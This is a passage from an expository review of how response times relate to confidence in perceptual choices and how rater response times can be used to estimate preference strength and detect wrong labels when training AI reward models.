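Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because confidence in errors sometimes falls as the task gets easier even when people give the choice and rating in one action. In *Simultaneous modeling of choice, confidence, and response time in visual perception*, Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2022) proposed that people also form an impression of how clear the display is, whatever it shows. A pattern that stays on the screen longer looks clearer, and people can notice this even when they misjudge which way the pattern runs.

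Their model makes the choice in the same way as the two-stage model. A second total, which they call visibility, builds up alongside the first. Its average rate of increase is the size of the drift rate without its sign, so it grows faster on easier questions and is never evidence for one answer over the other. At a time τ after the choice, the person combines the two:

confidence = w × (evidence for the chosen answer) + (1 − w) × (visibility)

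The weight w lies between 0 and 1. When w = 1, the model reduces to the two-stage model. When w is small, people are more confident on easy questions, even when they answer incorrectly.

They tested the model on two experiments in which people used a joystick to report their choice and confidence together. In one, 16 people judged whether a grating was horizontal or vertical. It appeared for between 8 and 133 milliseconds before a checkerboard covered it. In the other, 42 people judged whether dots moved up or down. As the displays got easier, confidence in errors rose from 14% to 59% of the scale for the gratings and from 39% to 87% for the dots. The top figures come from very few errors, because almost nobody got the easiest displays wrong.

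Hellmann and colleagues compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of misfit that adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Lower scores are better. The table shows how much worse each rival model did, on average, than the model with both evidence and visibility.

| Rival model | Gratings | Moving dots |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 256 | 28 |
| Best race model (balance of evidence and time) | 892 | 170 |
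| Visibility but no evidence after the choice | 630 | 269 |

A model in which confidence depends on decision time alone fit the gratings data worst, 5,783 points behind. The combined model fit best for all 16 people in the gratings experiment but for only 27 of the 42 who judged dots. The plain two-stage model fit best for 10 of the other 15.

Some of the fitted values were implausible. The combined model placed 67% of the response time for the gratings and 46% for the dots after the choice, although people gave their choice and rating in a single movement. For the gratings, it also left an average minimum of about 10 milliseconds for perceiving the display and moving the joystick, which is much too short.

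In their 2024 paper, Hellmann and colleagues combined this model with their time penalty, which divides by accumulation time raised to the power λ. The share of response time after the choice fell to 42% for the gratings and 15% for the dots. They then used four data sets to test whether adding the extra parameter was justified. The Bayes factor in the table compares the hypothesis that time improves the fit with the hypothesis that it does not, based on how well each predicts the differences between people's BIC scores. A value of 1 favours neither.

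| Data set | People | Average improvement in BIC | Bayes factor for an effect of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratings | 16 | 96 | 950 |
| Moving dots | 42 | 43 | 930 |
| Faint tilted stripes | 20 | 39 | 2.0 |
| Lines of different length | 6 | 1,366 | 3.7 |

The evidence is strong for the first two sets, both from Hellmann and colleagues' own laboratory, and inconclusive for the faint stripes. In the line data, which Pleskac and Busemeyer published in 2010, the improvement was huge on average but varied enormously across only six people. When Hellmann and colleagues added time to the plain two-stage model instead, the Bayes factors ranged from 0.5 to 4.6. Time therefore seems to lower confidence directly in some tasks, but the strength of the evidence depends on what else the model includes.

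With the gratings, response time and confidence were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.05, yet the model with a time penalty fitted best for each of the 16 people. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that people ignore time. The penalty also does not require an accurate sense of time. In simulations, a moderately noisy one left the predicted relation between difficulty and confidence nearly unchanged.

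Confidence in errors fell with ease for both the stripes and the lines. The timing account predicts this for the lines, where people rated their confidence after choosing, but not for the stripes, where people gave their choice and rating together, as the people with the joysticks did. It is still unclear why the pattern differs between tasks. How much people can tell about clarity from the display itself probably matters, since visibility had no weight in the 2022 model for any of the six people who judged the lines.

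### Recordings from inside the brain

Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, looked for the second stage in the brain activity of patients with epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The patients judged whether dots moved left or right, moved a mouse to a target and then rated their confidence from 0 (sure of being wrong) to 100 (sure of being right). The researchers took the start of the mouse movement, on average 1.4 seconds after the dots appeared, as the moment of choice. Patients clicked on their target about 1.5 seconds later.

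Goueytes and colleagues fitted a race model with two linked tallies to the choices and response times of 15 patients, and let confidence depend on the tallies at some moment up to 1 second after the choice. Using only the patients' behaviour and not the recordings, they estimated this moment at 0.30 seconds after the choice on average (standard error 0.09). The model fitted 13 of the 15 patients better when the tallies continued after the choice. This alone is modest evidence, since letting the moment vary gives the model more freedom than fixing it at the choice. Stronger evidence is that patients with a later fitted moment gave confidence ratings that better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones (a correlation of 0.73).

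The recordings are consistent with this account. In the pre-supplementary motor area, a region on the midline that helps to prepare movements, electrical activity before the choice was related to confidence, but this relation had disappeared by the time the mouse moved. In the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, the relation continued well after the choice. Simulated tallies resembled the first pattern when they stopped at the choice and the second when they kept running. But no patient had enough suitable electrodes in both regions, so the researchers could not compare the regions directly with a statistical test.

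Patients changed direction in midcourse on about 10% of trials, somewhat more often than van den Berg and colleagues' participants. The dots stayed on the screen while the patients moved the mouse, so they could use new evidence as well as evidence still being processed when they began to move.

### When to ask

What a confidence rating measures depends partly on when people give it. If they give it in the same action as the choice, it reflects much the same evidence as the choice and can miss errors that they notice a moment later. On the figures above, people would report 79% confidence in their errors on an easy question if they gave the rating with the choice, and 39% if they gave it 0.7 seconds later. Someone who wants ratings to expose mistakes should therefore ask after the choice and leave the items on the screen. A button for changing the answer would also help, because people in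 van den Berg and colleagues' task mostly gained when they changed their minds.

The confidence scale also matters. Both Calder-Travis and colleagues and Goueytes and colleagues used scales that run down to certainty of being wrong. Hellmann and colleagues used joystick scales that ran from "unsure" to "sure", which makes sense when people choose and rate at once. When the rating follows a separate choice, though, a recognised error gets the same rating on such a scale as a pure guess.

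Ratings given after different intervals are also hard to compare. If one group rates its answers 0.6 seconds after choosing and another takes 0.9, the second will seem to know its own mistakes better even if both weigh evidence equally well. Researchers can check for this by recording the times of the choice and the rating separately. The intervals in these experiments are fractions of a second because people were judging dots, lines and stripes. Someone comparing two long texts might reread a paragraph before rating their choice, so the second stage could last much longer than the 0.3 to 0.9 seconds estimated here.

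## Response time as a measure of preference strength

Preference labels don't record how much better the rater found the chosen response. A reward model has to infer the strength of the preference from how often one kind of response beats another, which is difficult because raters usually judge each pair only once. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains why strength matters. A system choosing between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic needs to know how much better the good outcome is. Response time might supply this information, and since 2024 several groups have used it to train reward models.

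### Why a quick choice suggests a strong preference

If the drift rate is the difference in value between two items, stronger preferences lead to faster decisions. Real choices often follow this pattern. Kaufmann and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose between foods faster when they liked one much better, and took longer to choose between gambles when they were nearly indifferent. Sawarni and colleagues cite Konovalov and Krajbich's 2019 paper *Revealed strength of preference* and Tyebjee's 1979 marketing study of brand preferences.

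The pattern has exceptions. People can be slow when they value both options highly and the options conflict, and in bargaining they may change their speed to mislead the other side.

In 2021 the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer argued in *Time Will Tell* that response times can reveal preferences that choices alone leave in doubt. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between A and B, and the difference they feel between the options varies each time. If they choose A 60% of the time, they seem to prefer A, but this follows only if the variation is symmetric, which the choices alone cannot establish. Suppose they also always take 2 seconds to choose A and half a second to choose B. If response time falls as the felt difference grows, the difference is small whenever they choose A and large whenever they choose B. If those differences are 0.25 and 1, and differences in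 favor of A count as positive, the average is 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.25, so the person prefers B on average.

Response times can therefore replace some assumptions about noise. According to Kaufmann and colleagues' summary of the results, an analyst who also assumes symmetric noise can predict preferences between options that the person never compared. An analyst who makes the stricter assumption that noise has the same form for every pair can also predict something about how often the person would choose each option.

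The argument depends on a felt difference that varies between occasions, as the drift rate does in Ratcliff's account of slow errors.

### Mean choice divided by mean decision time

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, turned the diffusion model into a simple estimate of strength. They write each choice as +1 for the first item or −1 for the second, and average the choices and the decision times for each pair. In the diffusion model, the mean choice is tanh(av) and the mean decision time is (a/v) tanh(av), so

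mean choice / mean decision time = v / a.

The hasty rater (a = 0.5, v = 1) and the careful one (a = 1, v = 0.5) choose the better item equally often, but their ratios are 2 and 0.5. This fourfold gap exaggerates the difference, because the hasty rater's preference is only twice as strong. We can use the ratio to rank the options for one person, whose boundary stays the same, but not to compare preference strengths between people with different boundaries.

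When items have measurable features, the method fits the ratios with a linear regression on the differences between the items' features. The fitted weights show how much the person cares about each feature, and they also predict preferences for pairs the person has not seen.

Response times help most when preferences are strong. With a boundary of 1, people choose the better item 98.2% of the time at a drift rate of 2 and 99.8% at a drift rate of 3. Fifty choices would hardly distinguish the two drift rates, but the mean decision times differ, at 0.48 and 0.33 seconds. For weak preferences, Li and colleagues found that response times added little but did no harm.

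Li and colleagues tested the method on a bandit problem, in which a learning system chooses its own questions and must find a person's favourite option within a limited total time. They used three recorded data sets, in which 42 people chose between gambles on foods, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a reference snack ten times, and 39 people chose between pairs of snacks. They fitted a diffusion model to each person, then ran 300 simulations of that person's choices and response times for each method and time limit. The system consistently misidentified the favourite less often when it used response times as well as choices than when it used choices alone.

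The method did about as well when it used the whole response time instead of the decision time. But non-decision times in these tasks averaged between 0.37 and 0.75 seconds, far less than it takes to read two long AI responses.

### A loss that tolerates errors in the times

Most preference data contain one label per pair, so nobody can average repeated choices. Sawarni and colleagues instead train one model to predict the decision time for a pair and another to predict the reward difference. With the boundary fixed at 1, the reward difference r equals the mean choice divided by the mean decision time. An obvious way to train on this is to minimise the average of

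(Y − r·t)²,

where Y is the choice, coded as +1 or −1, and t is the predicted mean decision time. The trouble is that any error in t goes straight into r. If the true reward difference is 0.5, the mean choice is 0.462 and the mean decision time 0.924. A time model that is 20% too low, at 0.739, makes r come out as 0.625.

Their loss uses the observed decision time T as well, and a rough first estimate of the reward difference, r₁, which can come from ordinary training on choices:

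(Y − (T − t)·r₁ − r·t)²

The added term corrects for the gap between the observed and predicted times. With the same 20% error and a first estimate of 0.6, the estimate of r is 0.475. The remaining error of 0.025 comes from the product of the errors in the time and the first estimate, so it disappears if either one is right. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

For rewards that are a linear function of an item's features, they prove that the error of choice-only training grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows much more slowly. As with the snack choices, the reason is that people nearly always make the same choice between two very unequal items.

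All the response times in the tests were simulated. Some tests used artificial items, and the image test used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 examples of pictures that AI models made from text prompts. An existing scoring model supplied the "true" reward of each picture, and a diffusion process generated both the choices and the times. The new loss gave the lowest error in estimated reward, but the test could not show whether people comparing pictures behave like a diffusion process.

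### Ranking comparisons by speed

Kaufmann and colleagues dropped the diffusion model and kept only the order of the response times. Their method, ResponseRank, groups comparable judgements into strata, usually by rater. Within each stratum, it sorts the labels from fastest to slowest and treats that order as a ranking from strongest to weakest preference. Grouping by rater keeps a generally slow rater from appearing to have generally weak preferences.

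Each comparison has a score s, the reward of the chosen item minus the reward of the rejected one. An extra entry with a score fixed at 0 always goes at the bottom of the ranking. Training makes the observed ranking as probable as possible under the Plackett–Luce formula, in which each place goes to one of the remaining entries with a probability proportional to exp(s). For two comparisons with scores s₁ and s₂, the first being the faster, the probability of the ranking is

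exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1).

With scores of 1.7 and 0.5, this probability is 42%, and it would be 17% if the weaker preference had been faster. The entry at 0 trains the model to predict which item won, since each chosen item should score higher than the rejected one. When a stratum has only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so labels without a recorded time can be used in the same training.

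Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on artificial items, with 50 training comparisons spread over five simulated sources of different speeds. Over 100 runs, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data, needing the most when a diffusion model generated the times. With all the data, ResponseRank raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.7% in the diffusion simulation, and from 77.7% to 82.1% when neither choices nor times had noise. Shuffling the times lowered accuracy to between 67% and 69%, well below ordinary training, which doesn't use times.

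Kaufmann and colleagues then used the recorded judgement times in MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 pairs of AI responses, each with four labels from a pool of 227 people. They trained reward models on one label per pair, ranking labels two at a time, with both labels from the same rater and for responses of similar length. The table shows scores on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models, averaged over 30 runs.

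| What decided the order of the labels | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 52.6% |
| Chance | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |

Ranking by response time did about as well as ranking at random, scoring 72.4% against 72.2% on held-out MultiPref pairs. Both scored slightly higher than ordinary training at 70.9%, but ordinary training reached 74.2% when it stopped one pass through the data earlier. The good result with agreement suggests that the method works when the signal is informative, and that response time was not informative in this data set.

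Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among raters as a stand-in for true preference strength and found that it correlated only weakly with response time, at −0.05 overall and a median of −0.08 within raters. The within-rater median weakened to −0.05 when they compared only texts of similar length. Response time correlated much more strongly with text length, with a median of 0.47 within raters.

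Their explanation is that the recorded time covered more than the choice, since raters also had to judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, say how strong their preference was and justify it. That is plausible, and a simpler task might give a better signal. But the recorded time would still include reading, and dividing the responses into finer groups by length made little difference.

### The average preference of anonymous raters

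Raters differ in taste, and public data sets often do not identify the raters. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how response times can help to estimate their average preference. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer response B, with a drift rate of −0.5, and 30% strongly prefer response A, with a drift rate of 2. The average drift rate is +0.25, which favours A. But if every rater has a boundary of 1, only 48% of the labels favour A, so a reward model trained on the labels would score B slightly higher.

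Using average preference strength as the goal is an ethical choice, because it lets a minority with strong preferences outweigh a majority with weak ones. Echenique and colleagues take this goal from utilitarian welfare economics and point out that it requires a measure of preference strength, which choices alone do not reveal.

Their method multiplies each label, coded as +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on the decision time t, and averages the results. In the notation used here the weight is

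w(t) = Σ (c²/t − 1) exp(−c²/(2t)) / Σ ± c exp(−c²/(2t)),

where c takes the values a, 3a, 5a and so on, and the signs in the lower sum alternate, starting with plus. For quick answers only the first terms matter, and the weight is nearly a/t − 1/a. With a boundary of 1 it falls steeply with time:

| Decision time | 0.05 s | 0.1 s | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 19 | 9 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

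For any fixed drift rate, the average of the weighted labels equals the drift rate exactly. Averaging over many raters therefore gives their average drift rate, even if each rater contributes only one label. The proof uses the fact that choice and decision time are independent when the drift rate is fixed, so errors and correct answers have the same distribution of decision times.

The weight depends on the boundary, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the same response times. They average exp(−λt) for a large λ, so that only the quickest answers count, and use the fact that very quick answers become rarer as the boundary rises. Comparing the averages for λ and 4λ cancels most of the remaining error. The method allows drift rates to differ between raters but assumes that all raters share one boundary.

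The researchers tested their method on 13,793 recorded choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today, from $0.50 to $9.50, and $10 after a delay of a day to a year. They estimated each person's preferences separately, took the average as the target, and tried to recover it from a sample of unlabelled choices. They scored the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of preference weights are in the same proportions. With 5,000 choices, their method reached about 0.998, while a choice-only model levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement was consistent but small, because the choice-only model was already very close. The advantage was clearer in simulations that measured the size of the preference as well as its direction, where choice-only training kept a fixed error however many labels it had.

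Echenique and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that standard data sets for aligning language models do not yet include response times. MultiPref is an exception, though its times cover the whole annotation task, not just the choice.

### Response times as context

Training a new reward model for every new group of raters is expensive. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) instead uses a single trained model that takes a few of a new person's past comparisons as input. The model must infer from these what the person likes and predict their next choice without any change to its parameters.

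They first prove that a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with a single simplified layer fails on choices alone. For each past comparison, it multiplies the choice by the difference between the two items' features. It then averages the results and converts the average into a prediction with a fixed linear rule. But the average levels off as preferences get stronger. For an item difference of 1, the mean choice is 0.76 when the preference parameter is 2 and 0.96 when it is 4, so a rule scaled to give the right answer for 2 would give about 2.5 for 4. More data cannot fix this error because it comes from the rule.

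The proof by Sun and colleagues covers only one very simple network, though they present the result as a limit on binary choices in general. Ordinary logistic regression can recover the parameter from enough varied choices, and a deeper network might learn to do something similar. Response time makes the problem easier because the mean choice divided by the mean decision time, for example, grows in proportion to the preference without leveling off. Sun and colleagues report that adding response times lets the model adapt to people unlike those in its training data, on both synthetic and recorded human decisions.

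The table shows which of these tests used response times that people actually produced.

| Method | Kind of choice in the tests | Response times |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Snacks and gambles on foods | Simulated, from models fitted to recorded data |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Artificial items and AI-made pictures | Simulated |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Artificial items | Simulated |
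| Kaufmann and colleagues | AI responses in MultiPref | Recorded |
| Echenique and colleagues | Artificial choices | Simulated |
| Echenique and colleagues | Money today or later | Recorded |
| Sun and colleagues | Synthetic and human decisions | Simulated and recorded |

### When errors and correct answers differ in speed

The methods of Li, Sawarni, Echenique and their colleagues all start from the basic diffusion model, in which errors and correct answers to the same pair are equally fast. In real data, errors can be slower or faster than correct answers, and this affects some of the formulas more than others.

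The ratio of mean choice to mean decision time equals v/a whether errors are fast or slow, provided that the starting points average 0 and the drift rate is constant. The argument is the same as for the mean decision time formula, which still holds if the starting point varies around 0. If the drift rate varies, slow decisions count for more, and the ratio underestimates the average v/a. The loss of Sawarni and colleagues targets the same ratio, so it has the same strength and weakness.

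By contrast, the weights of Echenique and colleagues allow any variation in drift rate, so the slow errors it causes don't harm the estimate. Variation in starting point does harm it, because it produces quick answers that have little to do with preference strength, and the weights magnify their effect. The table compares the two estimates when the weights assume a boundary of 1, which is the true boundary in all but the last two rows.

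| Departure from the basic model | True average drift rate | Mean choice / mean decision time | Average of weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drift rate of 2 on half the trials, 0.5 on the rest | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Starting point of +0.5 on half the trials, −0.5 on the rest | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| One label in ten is a fast guess, taking 0.1 s | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| The rater's boundary is 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.1 |
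| The rater's boundary is 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

The last two rows may matter most for groups of raters. A hasty rater and a cautious one with the same preference would count as 3.1 and 0.14, a roughly 22-fold difference. Caution does vary this much in practice, as Li and colleagues estimated boundaries from 0.72 to 2.47 among people choosing between food gambles. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may differ between raters and suggest allowing for different boundaries as a next step.

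### What a fast guess does to the estimates

All five methods treat a faster answer as a sign of a stronger preference, so a label can look like a strong preference when the rater gave it without reading the responses. Under the weighting used by Echenique and colleagues, a guess after 0.1 seconds gets a weight of 9 and a considered answer after 1 second gets 0.16, so one guess has as much influence as 58 of the considered answers.

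If guesses favour each response equally often, they mostly cancel in the average but make it much noisier. With a boundary of 1 and a drift rate of 0.5, guesses at 0.1 seconds on 5% of labels would, by a rough calculation, more than double the variance, so a company would need about twice as many labels for the same precision. Guesses can also distort the estimated boundary, which depends on the quickest answers. With 5,000 labels, 5% of guesses at 0.05 seconds would lower the estimate from 1 to about 0.55, although guesses at 0.1 seconds would hardly change it.

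Guesses are more harmful when they lean one way. Suppose 5% of the labels come from people who pick the longer response after 0.1 seconds without reading either. Those labels add 0.05 × 9, or 0.45, to the estimated average preference for the longer response. If the real average preference is 0.5, the estimate rises to about 0.93, and a reward model trained on such estimates would learn to favour longer responses.

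The ratio is much less sensitive to guesses that favour neither side, because they lower the mean choice and the mean decision time together. Sawarni and colleagues' loss also limits the effect of a single guess. For a pair with a true reward difference of 0.5, a label at 0.1 seconds pulls the estimate towards 1.5 if it favours the better item and towards −0.6 if it favours the worse one. A label at the average time pulls it towards 1.1 or −1.1. Very slow answers have a larger effect, so Sawarni and colleagues propose capping long times. A tendency to pick longer responses would still bias both methods, as it would bias ordinary training.

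ResponseRank also limits the damage from fast guesses because it uses only the order of the times, so a guess after a tenth of a second counts no more than any other answer that comes first in its stratum. Ranking each rater's answers separately also keeps a rater who always guesses from outranking all the careful ones. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that such outranking occurred in MultiPref when they ranked all the raters' labels together, which did worse on held-out pairs than ranking them at random.

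Strata do not help when a rater guesses only occasionally, because the guess is faster than the rater's real answers and so ranks at the top. Suppose the reward model scores a guessed label at −2, meaning it predicts the opposite preference, and scores an honest label by the same rater at +1. Ordinary training pushes the first score up with a force of 0.88 and the second up with a force of 0.27. With the guess ranked above the honest label, the forces become 0.96 and −0.44. The force on the guess rises only slightly, since it can never exceed 1, but training now pushes the honest label's score down.

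In a larger stratum, the guess can rank a larger number of honest labels too low. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked MultiPref labels by rater agreement and shuffled the agreement values of half of them, training on rankings of four or five labels did worse than ordinary training, while rankings of two were much more robust. But even rankings of two lost about 5 points on RewardBench 2 when the order was completely random, so small strata limit the damage but do not remove it.

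The simulated tests could not have detected these problems. Kaufmann and colleagues used a diffusion model with no variation in drift rate, starting point or non-decision time. Li and colleagues simulated people who never guessed, and removed answers faster than 200 milliseconds from one of the snack data sets before fitting. Li and colleagues say that relying on trustworthy response times is a limitation for crowdsourced work, where people's attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable answers.

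## Response time as a sign that a preference label is wrong

Raters answer quickly when they guess and also when one response is obviously better. Quick labels are therefore worth checking for errors first, but a training method can also reasonably count them as strong preferences and give them the most weight. How well response time identifies wrong labels depends on the mix of guesses, easy pairs and hard pairs, and on what makes a preference label wrong.

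### Three meanings of "wrong"

In a dots experiment, the computer records which way the dots moved. There is no such record of the correct answer for preferences, so a company has to choose what to check its labels against.

The clearest way to show that a label is wrong is to check it against a fact. If two responses differ only in a date, and the instructions ask for the more accurate response, a label that prefers the one with the wrong date is a mistake, whoever gave it. This test works only for pairs where a fact settles which response is better.

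A label can also contradict the rater's own later judgement, which comes closest to an error in the diffusion model. A single contradiction is weak evidence that the first label was wrong, though. Someone who picks their preferred response 70% of the time will contradict themselves on 42% of repeats, and the first label will be wrong in only half of those cases.

People often contradict themselves. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave 33 graduate students 720 pairs of AI responses. The students chose between the responses in each pair and, at a different time, scored each response separately. Their choices matched their scores 60% of the time if "no preference" counts as an answer. They chose the response they scored lower in only 12% of pairs, so the way a company treats ties strongly affects how many labels look wrong.

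Finally, a label can contradict the majority of a panel. Companies can apply this test to any pair that several people have judged, but it counts a rater with unusual taste as mistaken. The majority also depends on who is on the panel. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that some raters have no preference on some questions and answer only because the task demands it. Such a label carries no information, but it doesn't contradict anything the rater believes.

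### Scoring a flag

Two measures of how well a flag works are the share of flagged labels that are wrong and the share of wrong labels that it flags. The first determines how much good data a company loses or pays to check again. A rule that flags every label catches every mistake, but its flagged labels are no more likely to be wrong than labels in general.

The earlier sections suggest that very quick labels will often be wrong because some are guesses, and that slow labels will be wrong fairly often because hard pairs take longer and cause more mistakes. Accuracy should therefore be highest at medium response times, as in Henmon's experiment with lines.

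Suppose a company has 1,000 labels. Raters guessed on 100 of them and were right half the time. They made real judgements on the other 900, with 95% accuracy on 600 easy pairs and 70% accuracy on 300 hard pairs. That gives 50 wrong labels from guessing, 30 from judgements of easy pairs and 90 from judgements of hard pairs, or 170 in all. Suppose also that the guesses are fast enough to identify perfectly, and that a rule that flags slow answers catches 70% of the judgements of hard pairs and 20% of those of easy pairs.

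| Flag | Labels flagged | Wrong labels among them | Share of flagged labels that are wrong | Share of all wrong labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 100 | 50 | 50% | 29% |
| Slow answers | 330 | 69 | 21% | 41% |
| Both | 430 | 119 | 28% | 70% |
| 330 labels at random | 330 | 56 | 17% | 33% |

Flagging slow answers finds wrong labels better than chance, but not by much. Of the labels that are not guesses, 13% are wrong. The error rate is 21% for the slow ones and 9% for the other 570.

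Neither flag could do much better with these numbers. If a rule marked every hard pair and no easy one, only 30% of the labels it marked would be wrong, because the raters judged 70% of the hard pairs correctly. Half the labels marked by a perfect detector of guesses would be wrong, since a guess between two responses is right half the time. If more than half the labels a flag marked were wrong, the company should reverse those labels instead of deleting them.

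### Deleting, repeating and adding raters

Deleting the 330 slow labels removes 69 wrong ones and 261 good ones, of which 147 are on hard pairs. Hard pairs then make up 16% of the labels, compared with 33% of the real judgements before. A reward model trained on the remaining labels would learn least about pairs of nearly equal responses.

Wrong labels on hard pairs are less harmful than they seem. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70–30 split among raters corresponds to a score difference of about 0.85. If a company could find and delete only the wrong labels, the remaining choices would be unanimous and the model would learn a much larger difference.

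The table compares the options, assuming that the guesses fell on easy and hard pairs in the same proportions as the other labels. To add raters, the company gets a second opinion on each slow pair, asks a third person only if the first two disagree, and keeps the majority answer.

| Action | Extra judgements | Labels left | Wrong labels left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 170 | 17% |
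| Delete the guesses | 0 | 900 | 120 | 13% |
| Repeat the guessed pairs carefully | 100 | 1,000 | 133 | 13% |
| Delete the guesses and the slow labels | 0 | 570 | 51 | 9% |
| Delete the guesses and add raters on slow pairs | 430 | 900 | 97 | 11% |

Repeating guessed judgements is a good use of money because it replaces random answers with careful ones. It removes about 37 mistakes for 100 extra judgements, or about one for every three. Adding raters to the slow pairs removes only 23 mistakes for 430 judgements, or about one for every 19, because a majority of three raters is still wrong on 22% of the hard pairs.

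Replacing a slow label with one new judgement doesn't help, since the new judgement is just as likely to be wrong. Asking the same person again and keeping the label only if both answers match works less well than it would if the errors were independent. People repeat their answers to the same display more often than they would from noise alone, so a rater who judged a pair wrongly once will probably do so again.

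The time needed for extra ratings depends on what raters have to look at. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) collected between 11 and 44 votes on each object in a set of photographs. Each vote took about 2 seconds, so 11 votes took about 20 seconds. Raters who scored AI responses for *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) took about 150 seconds per score, so 11 scores would take nearly half an hour.

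### Wrong answers that took no longer

The example assumed that slow answers are less accurate. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) could check this against known answers. They showed 2,784 crowd workers ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly read from it, and asked whether the figure was right. Experts had already established the correct values, and the researchers had planted the mistakes themselves.

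The workers took 55 seconds on average whether their judgement was right or wrong. The total time each worker spent on the task was also almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation below 0.04.

The kind of mistake may be part of the reason. Workers caught 82% of the planted spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. On one table, where the figure was correct under a rule that few people knew, only 21% got it right. In the diffusion model, the average drift rate on these tables was negative, meaning that the evidence led most people toward the wrong answer, so their errors need not have been slow. Adding raters and taking the majority answer would lower accuracy, since a majority of three people who are each right 31% of the time is right only 23% of the time.

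Difficult items and cautious people both lead to longer response times, but difficulty lowers accuracy while caution raises it, so the two effects may also have cancelled out. When Beck and colleagues set aside the two tables with by far the lowest accuracy, the tables that took longer had slightly lower accuracy, as expected if slow responses are more often wrong. But in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, people who spent more time were more accurate, which fits the earlier point about cautious people.

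*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar result for crowd workers who sorted texts into categories. Workers who took ten minutes longer over the whole survey did very slightly worse (p = 0.06), but the difference disappeared once the analysis included the workers' other characteristics and the task. The researchers had planned to use the time spent on each text, but the way they randomised the order of the texts made those times impossible to recover.

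Slower answers are better in some tasks. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) reviews results from PIAAC, an international survey of adults' skills. Quick answers were more often right in reading tasks that people do almost automatically, while slow answers were more often right in problem-solving. Extra time helped most on difficult items and for people of low ability. Choosing the friendlier of two greetings is more like the reading tasks, whereas checking two mathematical proofs is more like problem-solving. If a company flagged slow answers the same way in both, it would probably flag many of its most careful proof checks.

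These studies only observed how long people took. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, by Lim, Larson and colleagues, limited how long crowd workers could view an image before classifying it, and accuracy fell only slightly as the limit got shorter. Methods that combine several workers' answers could still keep overall accuracy up, though partly by filtering out the complex images, as in the example.

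### Disputed labels in Setswana

When the correct answers are unknown, researchers compare labels that people agree on with those they disagree on. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The labelling software recorded when each person submitted each label, and the researchers used the gap between one submission and the next as the time spent.

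The gaps were nearly identical whether all three people agreed on a tweet, two agreed or all three differed. Flagging slow or quick labels would have found disputed tweets no more often than chance.

Agreement fell during the project, from a kappa score of 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. People also sped up, from a median gap of about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But the two changes came at different times. Speed increased most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, when speed had already levelled off.

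Two other signs tracked the decline better. Two of the three people gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which suggests that they were paying less attention. Agreement was also much higher on tweets that all three labelled within a minute (0.98) than on those they labelled more than a day apart (0.65). Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people working at the same time have similar energy and ideas about borderline cases. The software hid each person's labels from the others, but people labelling the same tweet in the same minute could be talking to each other, which would also produce near-perfect agreement.

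The result is only moderate evidence against using response times. The response times were gaps between submissions, which include breaks, and disagreement alone is not enough to identify which of the three labels is wrong. Most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", a boundary that the researchers consider ambiguous in Setswana political comment. People may label comments near this boundary without hesitating if each of them settles on one side of it.

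### Reading during preference judgements

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded more than the total time. Their data set, PreferRead, contains 1,000 pairs of AI responses, each judged by three of 300 crowd workers. The text was blurred, and workers uncovered it by moving the mouse over it, so the researchers could see which words they read, for how long and in what order.

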